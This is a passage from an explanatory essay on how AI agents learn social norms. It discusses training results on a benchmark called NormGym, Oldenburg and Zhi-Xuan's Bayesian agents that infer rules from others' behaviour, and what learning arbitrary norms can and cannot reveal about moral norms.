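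| What the model practised | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Full test: goals and norm | Full test: goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Selecting the norm | 16.6%, then 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing permitted actions | 26.0%, then 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others | 53.4%, then 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Acting and judging | 39.7%, then 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

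The model that judged others had much the same task as the response predictor in the fishing village, which anticipated punishments without having a stake in them. It became quite good at judging but never completed a full test without a violation. Because all four kinds of practice used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, the experiment compares what the model practised rather than comparing prediction with reward. The result therefore doesn't prove that prediction is not enough.

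Another, simpler possibility is that the version that only judged scored zero because it could barely play. Before their practice began, the other three versions had learned to imitate successful episodes played by language models. The version that only judged had not, and it reached no more of its goals than the untrained model did.

The fairest comparison is between the version trained only to choose permitted actions and the version trained on both choosing and judging, because both started from the same imitation training. Adding judging raised success from 2.0% to 13.7%, or from one to seven of 51 café episodes (three for each of 17 norms), even though the mixed version practised each task half as much. The difference is suggestive, but a second run could easily change it. None of the training taught the model to learn from others during the full test, where its beliefs still hardly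 changed after it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions.

### Learning from what people pass up

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed agents that learn from the evidence these models did not use. Their agents live beside a river and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A newcomer joins three experienced agents who follow five rules. One rule forbids taking apples from someone else's land, and another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it is dirty. The agents do not punish each other. The newcomer considers 68 possible rules and initially gives each a probability of 5%.

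The newcomer then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, so a rule becomes more probable when people do things that would be less likely without it. Suppose an agent free to take a neighbour's apple would take it 80% of the time, and an agent bound by a rule against this would take it only 10% of the time. The chance of an agent walking past the apple is then 90% with the rule and 20% without it, so each time the newcomer sees this, the odds in favour of the rule grow by a factor of 4.5. Starting from 5%, the probability of the rule rises to 19%, 52%, 83% and then 96%. The newcomer starts to obey the rule once its probability passes 95%.

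Evidence against a rule changes belief just as fast. Each time someone takes such an apple, the odds that the rule exists fall by a factor of eight, so two such acts reduce a 50% belief to under 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol saw 173 such acts.

To reason like this, the newcomer has to know what others want. Walking past an apple isn't evidence of a rule if the agent isn't hungry. The designers gave their agents this knowledge, along with the list of possible rules and a good model of how the world works, which helps explain why they learned most of the five rules within 300 steps. Earlier agents that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. The models in *NormGym* had to think of the possible rules themselves.

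By the end, the Bayesian newcomers had found 83% of the five real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules they accepted were real. One false rule prohibited moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody ever broke it, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. The newcomers also doubted the real obligation for farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to deliver the apples and often failed, which the newcomers took as evidence that the obligation didn't exist. A person might have seen that the farmers were trying to pay a debt.

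This kind of learning can also sustain rules across generations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each agent a limited lifespan and replaced it at death with a child that had to learn the rules. The rule against picking the last apples in a patch survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every child had five others to watch. All the obligations eventually disappeared, even with lifespans of 600 steps. A child could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also reconsidered which uncertain rules to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

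No agent in these experiments had to learn to care about rules, because breaking a rule it believed existed automatically lowered its reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they studied how agents learn what the rules are and left motivation aside, since designers can often build it in. Three agents that started with no rules came to agree on several. Many of these were useless, such as never moving while facing east, because an agent built to obey whatever rules exist has no reason to consider what a rule is for.

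### What arbitrary norms can tell us about moral ones

Arbitrary norms, such as which way the queue bends in a particular café, make a good test of learning because a model can't already know them. It is hard to find out whether a language model could learn from experience that cheating is wrong, because it has already read so much about cheating.

Learning such rules also matters morally, because people often apply moral categories using local conventions, such as those that decide who caught a fish first. Pushing into a queue is unfair, for example, but the queue's shape is arbitrary, and a newcomer who doesn't know where it runs can't tell who has pushed in.

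But a newcomer can learn an arbitrary norm only from what others do and how they react, while many moral norms have reasons that a newcomer could see unaided. Anyone can realise that a theft has left the victim without a day's food, even if they never see the thief punished. How a model gets its evidence also matters more for moral norms. A model does little damage if it has to break the queue rule once to learn it, but if it had to hurt someone to discover that people object, it would already have failed morally, however quickly it learned from the sanction.

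A model with a moral failing could even score well. Seven of the 50 norms in *NormGym* assign doors, seats or space by social group. A person who noticed that customers from one group had to use a separate door might understand the rule and refuse to follow it, but that refusal would be scored as a failure. The groups are only shirt colours, so obeying wrongs nobody, and the scores can't show whether a model would hesitate to follow a rule that did wrong someone. The newcomer also can't sanction anyone, so *NormGym* leaves out the enforcement covered by the fourth test.

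The researchers could look for a moral distinction with a small change to the experiment. Agents can already push one another out of a place, and one that barges in loses 5 points. The researchers could remove that penalty, let the community ignore pushing, and enforce only the shape of the queue. If a newcomer then waited in the correct bend but shoved others out of their seats, it would have learned what this community punishes but not why anyone might object to being shoved.
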